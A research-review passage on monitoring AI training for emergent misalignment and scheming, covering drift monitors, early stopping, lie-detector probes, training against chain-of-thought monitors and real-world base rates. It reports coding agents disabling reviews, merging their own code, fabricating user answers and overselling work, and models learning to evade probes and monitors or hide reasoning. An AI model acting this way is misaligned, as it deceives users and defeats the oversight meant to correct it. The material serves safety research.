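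A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor flagged it if the predicted share was above 6%. Nghiem and colleagues chose this threshold using only the calibration runs. It lies between the level they treat as noise (about 1.4%) and the level at which misbehaviour becomes conspicuous (about 8%). A 5% threshold did very slightly better on their main score, but the monitor then missed 16% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 8%.

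Of 72 answers, four misaligned ones make 5.6% and five make 6.9%, so a single answer can change a checkpoint's classification from safe to dangerous.

The main test used 36 further runs on three datasets not used to train the forests: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of these (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. An alarm based on training loss, which developers record anyway, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16% of the safe ones.

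Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous, so 98% of the flags were correct. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, 33% of the flags would be correct. The confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so that 33% could be as high as 71% or as low as 18%.

### Early warnings or errors?

The monitor gave almost no advance warning. Of the 36 runs held out from calibration, 24 crossed the 6% line. The alarm sounded before the crossing in 4 of those 24 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in 4. The mean lead time was 0.4 training steps and the median was zero.

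Checkpoints were ten steps apart, so a mean lead of 0.4 steps is much smaller than the gap between measurements. The reported range and mean imply that one alarm came 20 steps early, three 10 steps early and four 10 steps late. All the early alarms were in runs on risky financial advice, three with LLaMA 3.1 and one with Qwen 2.5. Early warning may therefore depend on the particular pairing of model and dataset.

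All five false positives occurred in runs that later crossed the line. They are the early alarms from four runs, one of which was flagged twice, and they count as false positives because they came before the crossing. They are errors if the developer wants to know whether the current checkpoint is dangerous, but correct if the developer wants to know whether the run is heading for danger. Counted by run, the monitor flagged all 24 dangerous runs and none of the 12 harmless ones.

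The monitor flagged 5 of the 95 safe checkpoints in runs that later became unsafe and none of the 156 in runs that stayed safe, which is some evidence that the early flags were more than luck. If the monitor had flagged safe checkpoints at random at a rate of 2%, each run that stayed safe would have had a 23% chance of at least one flag over its 13 checkpoints, and about two or three of those 12 runs would have been flagged.

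However, the 12 harmless runs were easy to recognise as harmless, because they all used the number sequences, which hardly changed the models' activations. Finding no false flags in 12 runs is also compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 22% per run. If 2% of runs turned dangerous, as few as 8% of the flagged runs might be dangerous.

Noise in the labels could also explain some early flags. A checkpoint that would give misaligned answers 7% of the time can easily give only four in one set of 72. The monitor's flag would then be correct for the checkpoint's current state, and the apparent lead time would come from chance variation in the sampled answers.

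A further experiment tested the monitor on safe checkpoints that were harder to distinguish from dangerous ones. Nghiem and colleagues started with a dataset of stories that endorse reckless sport and generated a safety-conscious story for each prompt. They fine-tuned every model three times on each version. Training on the safe stories moved LLaMA's activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the monitor's forecast of misaligned answers stayed much lower. Across all four models, the monitor flagged 2 of 216 safe checkpoints and missed 6 of 96 dangerous ones. Four of those misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, and all six had misalignment rates only slightly above the threshold for counting as dangerous.

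A monitor with no lead time can still be useful. A developer could run it at every checkpoint, ask the resource-intensive questions only at the checkpoints it flags, and restore an earlier checkpoint if the answers are bad. This would undo the damage to the model but not anything an agent had already done outside its sandbox, so lead time matters most when the model can act while it is still in training.

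### Stopping at the last safe checkpoint

Returning to an earlier checkpoint works only if the model had learned its task before it went wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this on 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, with two random seeds. At regular checkpoints, each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

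To date the onset, they found the last checkpoint at which the insecure model's score did not differ significantly from its twin's, and called that checkpoint safe. They measured task learning separately, as the share of its final skill at writing insecure code that the model had reached by that checkpoint.

Seven of the 23 runs with usable data became significantly misaligned, and only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so with both seeds. The table lists the seven runs, and its last column shows the results of the same dating method for TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

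| Run | Last safe step for alignment (of 40) | Task skill by then | Last safe step for truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 100 | 8 | 93% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, seed 200 | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, seed 200 | 36 | 99% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 100 | 24 | 97% | No significant decline |
| Qwen3-235B, seed 200 | 12 | 75% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, seed 200 | 32 | 100% | No significant decline |
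| Llama-3.1-70B, seed 200 | 28 | 87% | 32 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the task at the last safe checkpoint. Five of the seven runs had learned at least 90%, and the worst had learned 75%.

Calling a non-significant difference "safe" overstates the evidence. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished 1.34 points below its twin but counted as unaffected because the scores were so noisy, while a run of Qwen3-30B-Base with a gap of 1.00 counted as misaligned. Choosing the latest checkpoint that passes the test also tends to date the onset of misalignment too late, because any noisy checkpoint near the end can pass.

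Stopping early worked much less well for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and the last safe checkpoints came within the first four steps. By then the models had made, on average, 39% of their eventual progress in training loss, and none had made 90%. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the task and the misalignment were too similar to separate, since a model that has learned to give dangerous medical advice will do badly on questions about human safety.

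Truthfulness also sometimes fell before a model had learned much of the task. It declined significantly in 13 runs that trained models on code. In 11 of these, stopping early avoided the decline after the model had learned at least 93% of the task. The other two models had learned 6% and 0% of the task at their last safe checkpoints.

An early-stopped model may also retain a tendency that ordinary questions don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two such models with system prompts designed to bring out misbehaviour. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52% to 53% and well above the 21% to 27% of the version trained on secure code. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was closer to its secure-code version. Training had apparently changed Qwen before the standard questions revealed any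 misalignment, a gap that an early-stage detector could use.

### Do internal signals move first?

Nadaf cites *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, as showing that single internal features resembling a persona, or type of character, can increase or reduce emergent misalignment. A feature that causes the misbehaviour could still become active only when the misbehaviour starts, in which case monitoring it would give no advance warning.

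Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 behavioural analysis by Arnold and Lörch in which alignment degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A detector of persona changes might therefore give early warning, but it could also raise many false alarms, because harmless fine-tuning changes a model's style too.

Nadaf looked for a warning sign at the first step of training. He used one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and collected pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to questions unrelated to the training data. For each pair he calculated a margin, the log-probability the model gives the misaligned answer minus the log-probability it gives the aligned one. He then worked out how much the first training step would increase this margin.

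Training on insecure code pushed the model harder than training on the same code with an educational framing in 69% of 75 groups of prompts, but the difference was only about 7% of the push they shared. On a measure adjusted for step size, ordinary harmless chat data scored higher than insecure code, so any threshold low enough to flag the insecure code would also have flagged the chat data.

The first step predicted how the margin would move on different prompts over the next 375 steps, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80, mostly because some prompts were easier to move than others whatever the training data. But the signal at the first step wrongly indicated that the insecure code was the more dangerous dataset. After training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

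Nadaf's other experiments give better evidence about where to look for warning signs. Before any fine-tuning, he had the model read identical text under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations formed a small set of directions, a "persona subspace". Much of this subspace was shared across four unrelated domains.

He then blocked these persona directions throughout a fine-tuning run, which cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

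These results suggest that the fault depends on a subspace a developer could locate before training. The subspace may not be specific to misalignment, because blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Nadaf did not track the subspace across checkpoints, so its lead time as a warning sign is unknown.

### From small runs to frontier training

Frontier developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from the scores its attempts receive. Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether their monitor would work during this kind of training, but they did test several smaller changes, shown in the table below. All the results use the random forest, and all but the last row use the 6% threshold. The result in the last row held at every threshold they tried from 5% to 30%.

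| Change from the calibration runs | AUROC | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| New datasets only | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Reworded instructions for finding the traits | 0.984 | 8.8% | 2.0% |
| Training all the weights instead of a small added set | 0.931 | 21.7% | 0% |
| A larger model, Phi-4 14B | 0.992 | 0% | 7.4% |
| A larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.832 | 100% | 0% |
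| A model that was misaligned when training began | Not reported | 100% | 0% |

After these changes, the monitor still mostly ranked checkpoints correctly, but its threshold often stopped working. On Qwen 14B, it ranked dangerous checkpoints above safe ones much more often than not, but it flagged no checkpoints. Fitting a new forest to Qwen 14B's own calibration runs cut the miss rate to 16%.

That remedy would be expensive for a frontier developer, which would have to make copies of its own model misaligned on purpose. The copies would also have to become misaligned enough to give the forest dangerous checkpoints to learn from. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed the reckless sports stories and every dataset of harmful advice from the calibration data. This left LLaMA's forest with three dangerous checkpoints and Qwen's and Gemma's with none, and all three forests missed every dangerous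 checkpoint in the advice runs. Mistral's forest still had 65 dangerous checkpoints to learn from and missed 2% of those in the advice runs.

The last row of the table may matter most for reinforcement learning, which usually follows other stages of training. The monitor measures how far a model has changed from its starting point, which is probably why it failed to flag a model that already had its fault at the start. Recalibrating the monitor did not restore reliable performance.

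Longer training causes false alarms. On a harmless run of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main direction of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints. A version that adjusted for the number of steps flagged none with three of the models and 3% with Gemma, and still caught every dangerous checkpoint in a comparable harmful run. Developers can correct for training length, but they need long harmless runs to calibrate on.

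In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, larger models became more misaligned after training on insecure code, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and misalignment across 13 models. That result depends heavily on a few very large models, but it is a reason not to estimate a frontier model's base rate of emergent misalignment from tests on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Which precursors lead to scheming?

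How often one fault accompanies or precedes another varies greatly across the three studies. Training on insecure code led to broad misalignment in 7 of 23 runs, while training on reckless medical advice did so in all 12 models. A detector of narrow bad behaviour would therefore give mostly false warnings of broad misalignment in the coding runs, but no false warnings in the medical models.

Loss of truthfulness was a poor early warning of broad misalignment in the code experiments. Of the 13 runs in which truthfulness fell, five also became broadly misaligned, about 40%, compared with 30% of all runs. Truthfulness fell before alignment in only one of those five runs. Alignment fell first in three, and the two had the same last safe checkpoint in the other. A truthfulness test would therefore have given a developer advance warning in one of the seven misaligned runs.

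In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to cheat by exploiting flaws in its scoring (reward hacking). Schreiber and Goldstein cite *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), which found that training on examples of such cheating can cause emergent misalignment even when the examples contain nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in two smaller Qwen models. Nghiem and colleagues also cite research linking emergent misalignment to reward hacking, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues of reinforcement learning in production.

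None of the trait-space, early-stopping or persona-subspace experiments tested for scheming, so they don't show how often any precursor leads to it. Emergent misalignment is a doubtful substitute because it is overt. The models volunteer hostile answers to strangers' questions, and researchers use those answers to date the onset. A scheming model would answer all 72 questions well, so its checkpoints would be labelled "safe", and a monitor trained on those labels would not flag them.

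The sealed continuation of training suggested earlier could measure how often cheating models go on to scheme, but it would need a test for scheming that works even if the model hides it. It would also need many runs. If one cheating model in 50 went on to scheme, a study of 50 cheating models would have a 36% chance of seeing no scheming.

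## What happens to a detector that is used to train the model

When an early-stage detector flags a checkpoint for cheating, the developer will usually want to train the cheating away. If the developer rewards the model for avoiding flags, the flags may disappear either because the model has stopped cheating or because it has learned to hide it. A late-stage detector that the developer has not used in training may still distinguish the two cases, which is the main reason to keep the detectors separate.

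### Discarding failures or training against them

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay on monitors that read a model's chain of thought (CoT, its written reasoning), summarises an example by Matt MacDermott. A developer has a list of training methods, and 90% of attempts produce a misaligned model. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A small change to a misaligned model's weights would let it pass the test while staying misaligned.

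The developer could discard every model that fails and try another method until a model passes. Of 100 attempts, 10 would produce aligned models, and 9 of those would pass. The other 90 would produce misaligned models, and 9 of those would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned, and the developer needs five or six attempts on average to get a passing model.

The developer could instead penalise failure during training. A misaligned model would then need only a small change to pass, so nearly every model would pass and the chance of alignment would stay at 10%. The 50% figure follows from Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a judgement about training, based on the assumption that a model can learn to pass more easily than it can become aligned.

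Discarding models that fail a test helps much less when the test is weak. If 1% of training runs produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Passing seven independent tests of that strength would raise the chance to 56%. But if aligned models pass each test 90% of the time, only about one run in 118 would produce a model that passes all seven, and a large model is far too expensive to train that many times.

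The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but methods from one research community probably share many flaws. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But each failure is evidence that no method works, and divides the odds of alignment by 9. A model that passes after one failure has a 10% chance of being aligned, and one that passes after two failures has a 1.2% chance. If the developer always continued until a model passed, it would get an aligned model 10% of the time, so it would gain nothing by discarding the failures.

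Repeated selection can also make a test less reliable. Developers adjust their next attempt after a failure, so they gradually favour methods whose models pass. If this raised the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 50%, a model that passed would have only a 17% chance of being aligned. The test should still lose reliability more slowly than under direct training, because a pass or fail at the end of a run carries much less information than a penalty that adjusts the model's weights at every step.

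### Tests for training and tests in reserve

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* works out when training against a monitor reduces the risk. Suppose 30% of the models a developer might produce are aligned, 60% scheme in ways its monitor can catch, and 10% scheme in ways it can't. If training removes the detectable schemers and does nothing else, 75% of the remaining models are aligned and 25% are undetectable schemers, so both shares have risen by a factor of 2.5.

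Training may also favour one of the remaining groups. Write a for the original share of aligned models, w for the share of detectable schemers, and R for the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to undetectable schemers. Training lowers the share of undetectable schemers only if

R > 1 + w/a.

Here R would have to exceed 3. If the monitor caught only 10% of models and 80% were aligned, R would have to exceed 1.125. Training has to favour alignment more strongly when the monitor detects more scheming.

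This rule compares training with leaving the detectable schemers as they are. A developer that would otherwise discard them already has the 75:25 mix, so training improves that mix whenever R is above 1. In MacDermott's example R is about 0.1, because training makes detectable misalignment undetectable.

To estimate R, a developer needs other detectors that the training has not affected. A commenter on the essay objected that current detectors are probably too correlated for this, and that training against a monitor makes it useless for measurement. Someone replied that some training is still reasonable for frequent failures that each do little harm, such as deliberate underperformance, because a developer learns little from seeing the same failure again.

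Developers already train on imperfect stand-ins for good behaviour, such as a judge's opinion that an answer looks honest. Training on a good stand-in can raise the base rate of alignment enough to make up for losing it as a test. If training raised the chance of alignment from 10% to 60%, the developer would do better than the 50% it gets by discarding failures, even if the test became useless. But the developer couldn't use that test to find out whether the chance was now 60% or still 10%. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* therefore recommends using some stand-ins in training and reserving others for evaluation.

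The essay also quotes an exchange about whether developers should reserve a model's internal activity for detection instead of training on it. Neel Nanda, one of the researchers who questioned how deception detectors are evaluated, argued that nobody has established that training on internals is worse than training on behaviour. Bronson Schoen replied that developers need a detector they keep out of training, and that they will assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise. Nanda answered that internals offer many possible detectors, so one kind of probe might still work when another fails. They disagree partly about how likely different probes are to fail together, which experiments can measure.

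Another argument favours building detection before prevention. A developer that trains against scheming without a good detector might produce a model with an 80% chance of being honest and a 20% chance of scheming invisibly. The developer might learn more, and be safer, with a weak model that it knows is scheming. It also needs a detector to check whether prevention worked. This argument is strongest while models can do little damage. Agents have since escaped sandboxes and hacked companies, so waiting for better detectors is now riskier.

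### Lie detectors in preference learning

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) tested what happens when a detector influences training. In preference learning, labellers choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to write answers like the chosen ones. Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer. They simulated cheap labellers who prefer the deceptive answer and expensive labellers who prefer the truthful one.

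Cundy and Gleave used 5% of the data to train a linear probe on the model's activations. The probe then checked the answers in the remaining data, and suspected lies went to expensive labellers. A missed lie received the highest reward, 2, while a truthful answer received 1 and a flagged lie −1. With these rewards, labels favoured a missed lie over the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie 12% of the time. (The paper gives 5% for flagged lies, but its formula gives 12%.)

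Two ways of training on the labels were compared. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labels scores them. With DPO, the model learns only from a fixed set of answer pairs. The table shows three of the resulting models. The third column is calculated from the rewards.

| Training method | Probe's sensitivity | Pairs in which labels favour the lie | Lies told by the trained model |
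|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

In the middle row, the labels favoured the truthful response in most pairs, but the model lied almost every time. It had learned which lies the probe missed and told those. With GRPO, deception rose above 85% once the probe's sensitivity fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic sensitivities. This difference is evidence that a model's ability to explore makes evasion more likely.

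The results also depended on how strongly training penalised the model for moving away from a reference model. Developers measure this movement with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. With a probe that caught about 90%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference. Staying close to the reference model helped because that model was fairly honest to begin with.

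The probe was still somewhat useful after the model learned to evade it. Most of the lies from the model in the middle row scored just below the threshold used in training, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught more of them, with more false positives. Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a probe with a sensitivity above 90%, limit exploration, keep the penalty strong, and check with held-out monitoring whether the model has adapted to the probe.

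### From 1 billion to 405 billion parameters

Larger models might be better at evading a probe, but also easier to probe. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on five Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and six Qwen models with 0.6 to 32 billion. They used reinforcement learning throughout, adjusted the penalty so that every model moved about the same distance from its reference, and varied the probe's sensitivity from 60% to 99%.

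At 99% sensitivity, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. For Llama, the trend was robust at sensitivities of 80% and above, but at lower sensitivities it was only marginally significant and depended on a single run of the largest model. For Qwen, it was clear at 90% and 99% but not significant at 70% or below.

An undetected-lie rate of 14% is still high for a probe that originally caught 99% of lies. This is partly because the researchers set a stricter threshold for the final measurement than for the labelling, so the original threshold might have caught some of the missed lies.

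Results improved with model size even though, at sensitivities up to 80%, larger reward models favoured undetected lies more strongly. The larger reference models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and this appears to have outweighed the reward model's influence. A large model that started out deceptive might not follow the same trend.

A mismatch between the probe's training data and the model's answers weakened the method more than anything else tested. The table below gives Hollinsworth and colleagues' false-positive rates for probes set to catch 90% of lies. The last column assumes that a developer reuses the probe as a monitor, with a 1% base rate.

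| Model and probe's training data | Truthful answers flagged | PPV at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, same dataset | 0.3% | 75% |
| Llama, MASK (answers under pressure to lie) | 3.7% | 20% |
| Llama, simple true and false facts | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen, same dataset | 1.9% | 32% |
| Qwen, MASK | 43–67% | 1–2% |

The transferred probes led to about as few undetected lies as the matched ones, so a developer that measured only deception would miss the problem. Mismatch also arose when the researchers trained the probe on other models' answers and then trained the model on its own answers. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, such a probe flagged more than half of truthful answers at high sensitivity.

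The experiments leave out several conditions that might make evasion easier. The probe influenced only the labels and never scored the model's answers directly during reinforcement learning. None of the models wrote out its reasoning before answering, and the background information always contained enough to expose the lie. Few of the experiments used the largest model size.

### What happens to the detectors left out

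Training a model directly against a probe can make the probe stop working even though the model still contains the information the probe used. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained only on probe scores and a penalty for changing too much. With a fixed probe, the probe soon stopped flagging the models, but they continued to give harmful answers. When the researchers updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer. Honesty on MASK rose from 47% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the kind of probe.

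Nanda had expected regularly updating the probes to be more dangerous for later monitoring, because the model might learn to hide the property from all similar probes. But new linear probes fitted after this kind of training had AUROCs within 0.03 of those for the original models. This is encouraging, but the main check used written examples like those used to train the probes. It shows that the models still represented the difference between honest and dishonest text, but not that a new probe would catch a lie the model had learned to conceal.

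Other detectors can get worse even if the developer never trains against them. In *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, researchers at Aether Research trained Qwen3-8B on coding tasks where it could cheat by writing in the expected answers. They penalised the model when one detector rated it suspicious, and tracked the other detectors. Some detectors were language models that read the output or the reasoning, and others were probes.

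Researchers have distinguished evasion, where cheating looks less suspicious than before, from degradation, where a detector becomes worse at separating cheating from honest work. They measured degradation by the gap between the average scores of cheating and honest answers, divided by the typical spread of scores. An evaded detector can remain useful if the developer resets its threshold, but no threshold restores a degraded detector's earlier performance, because its scores contain less information about which answers are cheating.

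Training against either probes or weak language-model monitors degraded the other type of detector. Training against a strong language-model monitor, which the model rarely fooled, improved most of the other detectors. In one run against a weak monitor, the model began claiming hundreds of times that its code was perfect, which fooled the weak monitors. A strong monitor started rating honest answers as suspicious too, and its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The probes ended up no better than chance.

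These experiments used one model in one environment, with small samples and wide error bars, so the individual effects may not hold elsewhere. Still, they are direct evidence that giving two detectors different inputs isn't enough to keep their errors independent. The probes used the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text, so they degraded because the text had changed.

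Combining detectors in training may work better than using one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an Anthropic experiment that trained a model to hide backdoors in code. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when trained against a monitor of the code alone, and argued that the backdoors were harmless when trained against a monitor of the reasoning. When trained against both, it couldn't use its reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the reasoning monitor. However, a developer who used both detectors in training would need a third to check the result.

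A model can also learn to evade a monitor it has only read about. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a customer-support model learned to conceal product defects by training on documents written for the experiment. The documents also described a monitor of its reasoning and a threat to shut it down if the monitor found signs of concealment. Nobody penalised its reasoning, yet it learned to make its strategy harder to read. It denied defects in 55.6% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 39.5% of the denials. At least some damage of this kind is reversible, since further training cut denials to 24.5% and raised the share caught to 93.1%, reducing undetected denials from about 34% of cases to under 2%.

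Developers can also train against a detector by accident. Redwood Research warns in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that such mistakes can make evaluations seriously misleading. OpenAI investigated a similar mistake, in which its graders could see reasoning they were supposed to ignore. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence rules out a huge effect on the graders, but not a smaller one that seriously damaged later monitoring.

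### Keeping the second detector informative

The late-stage detector should still read a different signal from the early one, although the coding experiments suggest that this doesn't guarantee the two are independent. In those experiments, models that evaded a weak monitor reading only their output also tended to evade the same monitor when it read their reasoning too. Changing what a detector reads may therefore matter less if the same model judges it.

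The late-stage detector also needs its own labelled data, which must resemble what the trained model writes. Otherwise, false positives may become unmanageable, as they did for Qwen. The developer may need to collect new examples and refit the detector after training. Some of those examples should come from situations unlike those used in training, because a model that has learned to recognise one kind of test may recognise similar ones.

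A separate team should run the late-stage detector. If the people who choose the training methods see every score, they will start to favour methods that lower it, even if nobody adds the score to the reward. The separate team could instead tell them only whether the detector flagged the model, at a few fixed points. If it did, they should return to an earlier checkpoint or change the method, because penalising the flagged behaviour would turn the detector into another training signal. No experiment here compares one team with two, so this advice is based on the argument about selection and the record of accidents.

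The training software also shouldn't be able to query the late-stage detector, and the model's training data shouldn't describe how the detector works. The customer-support experiment suggests that a description alone can teach a model to evade detection.

None of these differences shows that a particular pair of detectors will stay independent. A developer can test this by training a copy of a model organism against the early-stage detector and measuring how much of the remaining bad behaviour the late-stage detector catches. If the late-stage detector's sensitivity fell from 90% to 45% in such a test, a clean late-stage result would lower a model's chance of being dangerous from 10% to 5.8%, instead of to the 1.1% that the original error rates imply.

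## How often dangerous behaviour occurs in real use

Every positive predictive value (PPV) so far has been calculated from an assumed base rate. To measure a base rate, researchers have to search records of ordinary work, in which nobody planted a fault, and count the harmless cases as well as the bad ones. Such records exist mainly for coding agents, which write and run software for a developer.

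### Coding agents in public projects

In 2026, the research organisation Transluce searched 8,600 coding-agent sessions for two kinds of misbehaviour. One was monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for instance by disabling tests or skipping a required review. The other was overselling, in which an agent leads the user to think its work is more complete or better tested than the transcript supports. The sessions came from Transluce's own coding and from SWE-chat, a public dataset. In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% severe overselling.

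A case counted as severe if the misconduct was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed the requirement that a reviewer approve any code added to a project's main branch, merged its own code and then restored the requirement. In another, a broken tool returned blank answers to all 16 questions an agent asked its user, so the agent made up the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions. When an agent skipped the automatic checks while saving its code, the case counted as monitor evasion but not as severe, because a person still had to approve the code.

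These cases are at most precursors to dangerous behaviour. The agents that switched off checks often reasoned that doing so was "pragmatic" for a small change, which looks more like overeagerness to finish than a hidden aim.

Claude Opus 5 judged each transcript using a detailed rubric. The researchers revised the rubrics after running them on 100 random sessions and comparing the results with a small hand-labelled set. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then made the best case against each severe flag and decided whether to overturn it. The researchers read the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

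This procedure favours specificity over sensitivity. Because a case must be flagged twice, the second check removes false positives but can't recover a case that the first judge missed. Under the rubrics, the judge could also call a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence. Omissions were especially hard to catch, because the judge had to search a whole transcript for a step that the agent never took.

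One user supplied almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. If 5% of the sessions came from this user, the rate would be about 19% in that user's sessions and 1% in everyone else's. Many other sessions had no review or monitoring to evade. If only half of all sessions had any, the rate among those sessions would be 3.8%.

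### OpenAI's internal alerts

OpenAI has reported much lower numbers for the coding agents its own staff use. The company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work) over five months, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

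Even if "tens of millions" of trajectories meant only ten million, moderate alerts would make up 0.01% of them. Transluce's figure for monitor evasion is 1.9%, which is 190 times as high. At that rate, ten million trajectories would contain 190,000 severe cases, or more than 1,200 a day, whereas OpenAI's monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day.

A developer choosing a threshold would reach very different conclusions from these two base rates. If a detector had 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, 26% of its flags would be correct at a base rate of 1.9%, but only 0.2% at 0.01%.

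### Why the figures differ so much

The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because almost everything about the measurements differs.

| | Transluce's figure for SWE-chat | OpenAI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases counted | Sessions judged to contain severe monitor evasion | Conversations with moderate-severity alerts |
| Total | Coding sessions | Agent trajectories |
| Users | Open-source developers who chose to share their sessions | OpenAI staff |
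| Rate | 1.9% | At most about 0.01% |

OpenAI's monitor looks for actions that seem inconsistent with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. It might rate a skipped code review as minor, or not count it at all. If organisations published rates under several shared definitions, readers could see how much of the gap comes from differences in how each organisation judges severity. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports chatbot failures under three definitions: harmful answers only, harmful answers plus failures to refuse, and both of those plus gibberish.

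The rate also depends on the unit counted. The SWE-chat dataset contains almost 18,000 sessions and about 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 calls per session. If each severe session contained one act of evasion, the rate would be 1.9% per session but about one in 5,800 per tool call. OpenAI's rate similarly depends on how it divides work into trajectories.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) also represents an unusual group of users. It collected sessions from developers who publish their code and had installed a tool that logs their agents' work. The paper describes them as early adopters, and about 69% of the data comes from one product, Claude Code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the saved code rose from under 20% in February to over 50% within eight months. People who write less of the code themselves may also check less of it, so a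 base rate can go out of date even if the models stay the same.

Several modest differences could together explain the whole gap, even if the agents behave identically. As a hypothetical example, if one unusual user doubled Transluce's rate, each session contained ten trajectories, and only one in ten of Transluce's severe cases would trigger a moderate alert at OpenAI, the combined factor would be 200, slightly more than the gap.

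OpenAI's monitor may also miss cases. Tarre reports that it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. This is good evidence that it catches conspicuous misbehaviour, but it could still miss cases that employees don't notice either. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Up to 0.1% of traffic is also outside the monitor's coverage, which could mean 10,000 trajectories in every ten million, or ten times the number of moderate alerts.

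### Incident counts without a denominator

Researchers outside the AI companies can't see most sessions, but they can count the incidents that users make public. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected about 3.4 million posts from X that mentioned AI along with scheming or an alarmed reaction, and included an image or a link to a chat. One language model screened the posts for possible incidents and kept 183,420. A second model scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. After merging reports of the same event, the researchers had 698 incidents that scored at least 5, dating from October 2025 to March 2026.

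The term "scheming-related" includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, meaning the evidence was clear but partial, minor in scope or somewhat doubtful. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent offered a code change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

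The count is evidence that such behaviour happens outside experiments, but it can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions these X users ran without posting about them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they would need the total number of sessions to estimate a model's propensity to scheme. Many people also never report what they see or can't share it because their work is confidential, and if a model successfully conceals its behaviour, the user has nothing to post.

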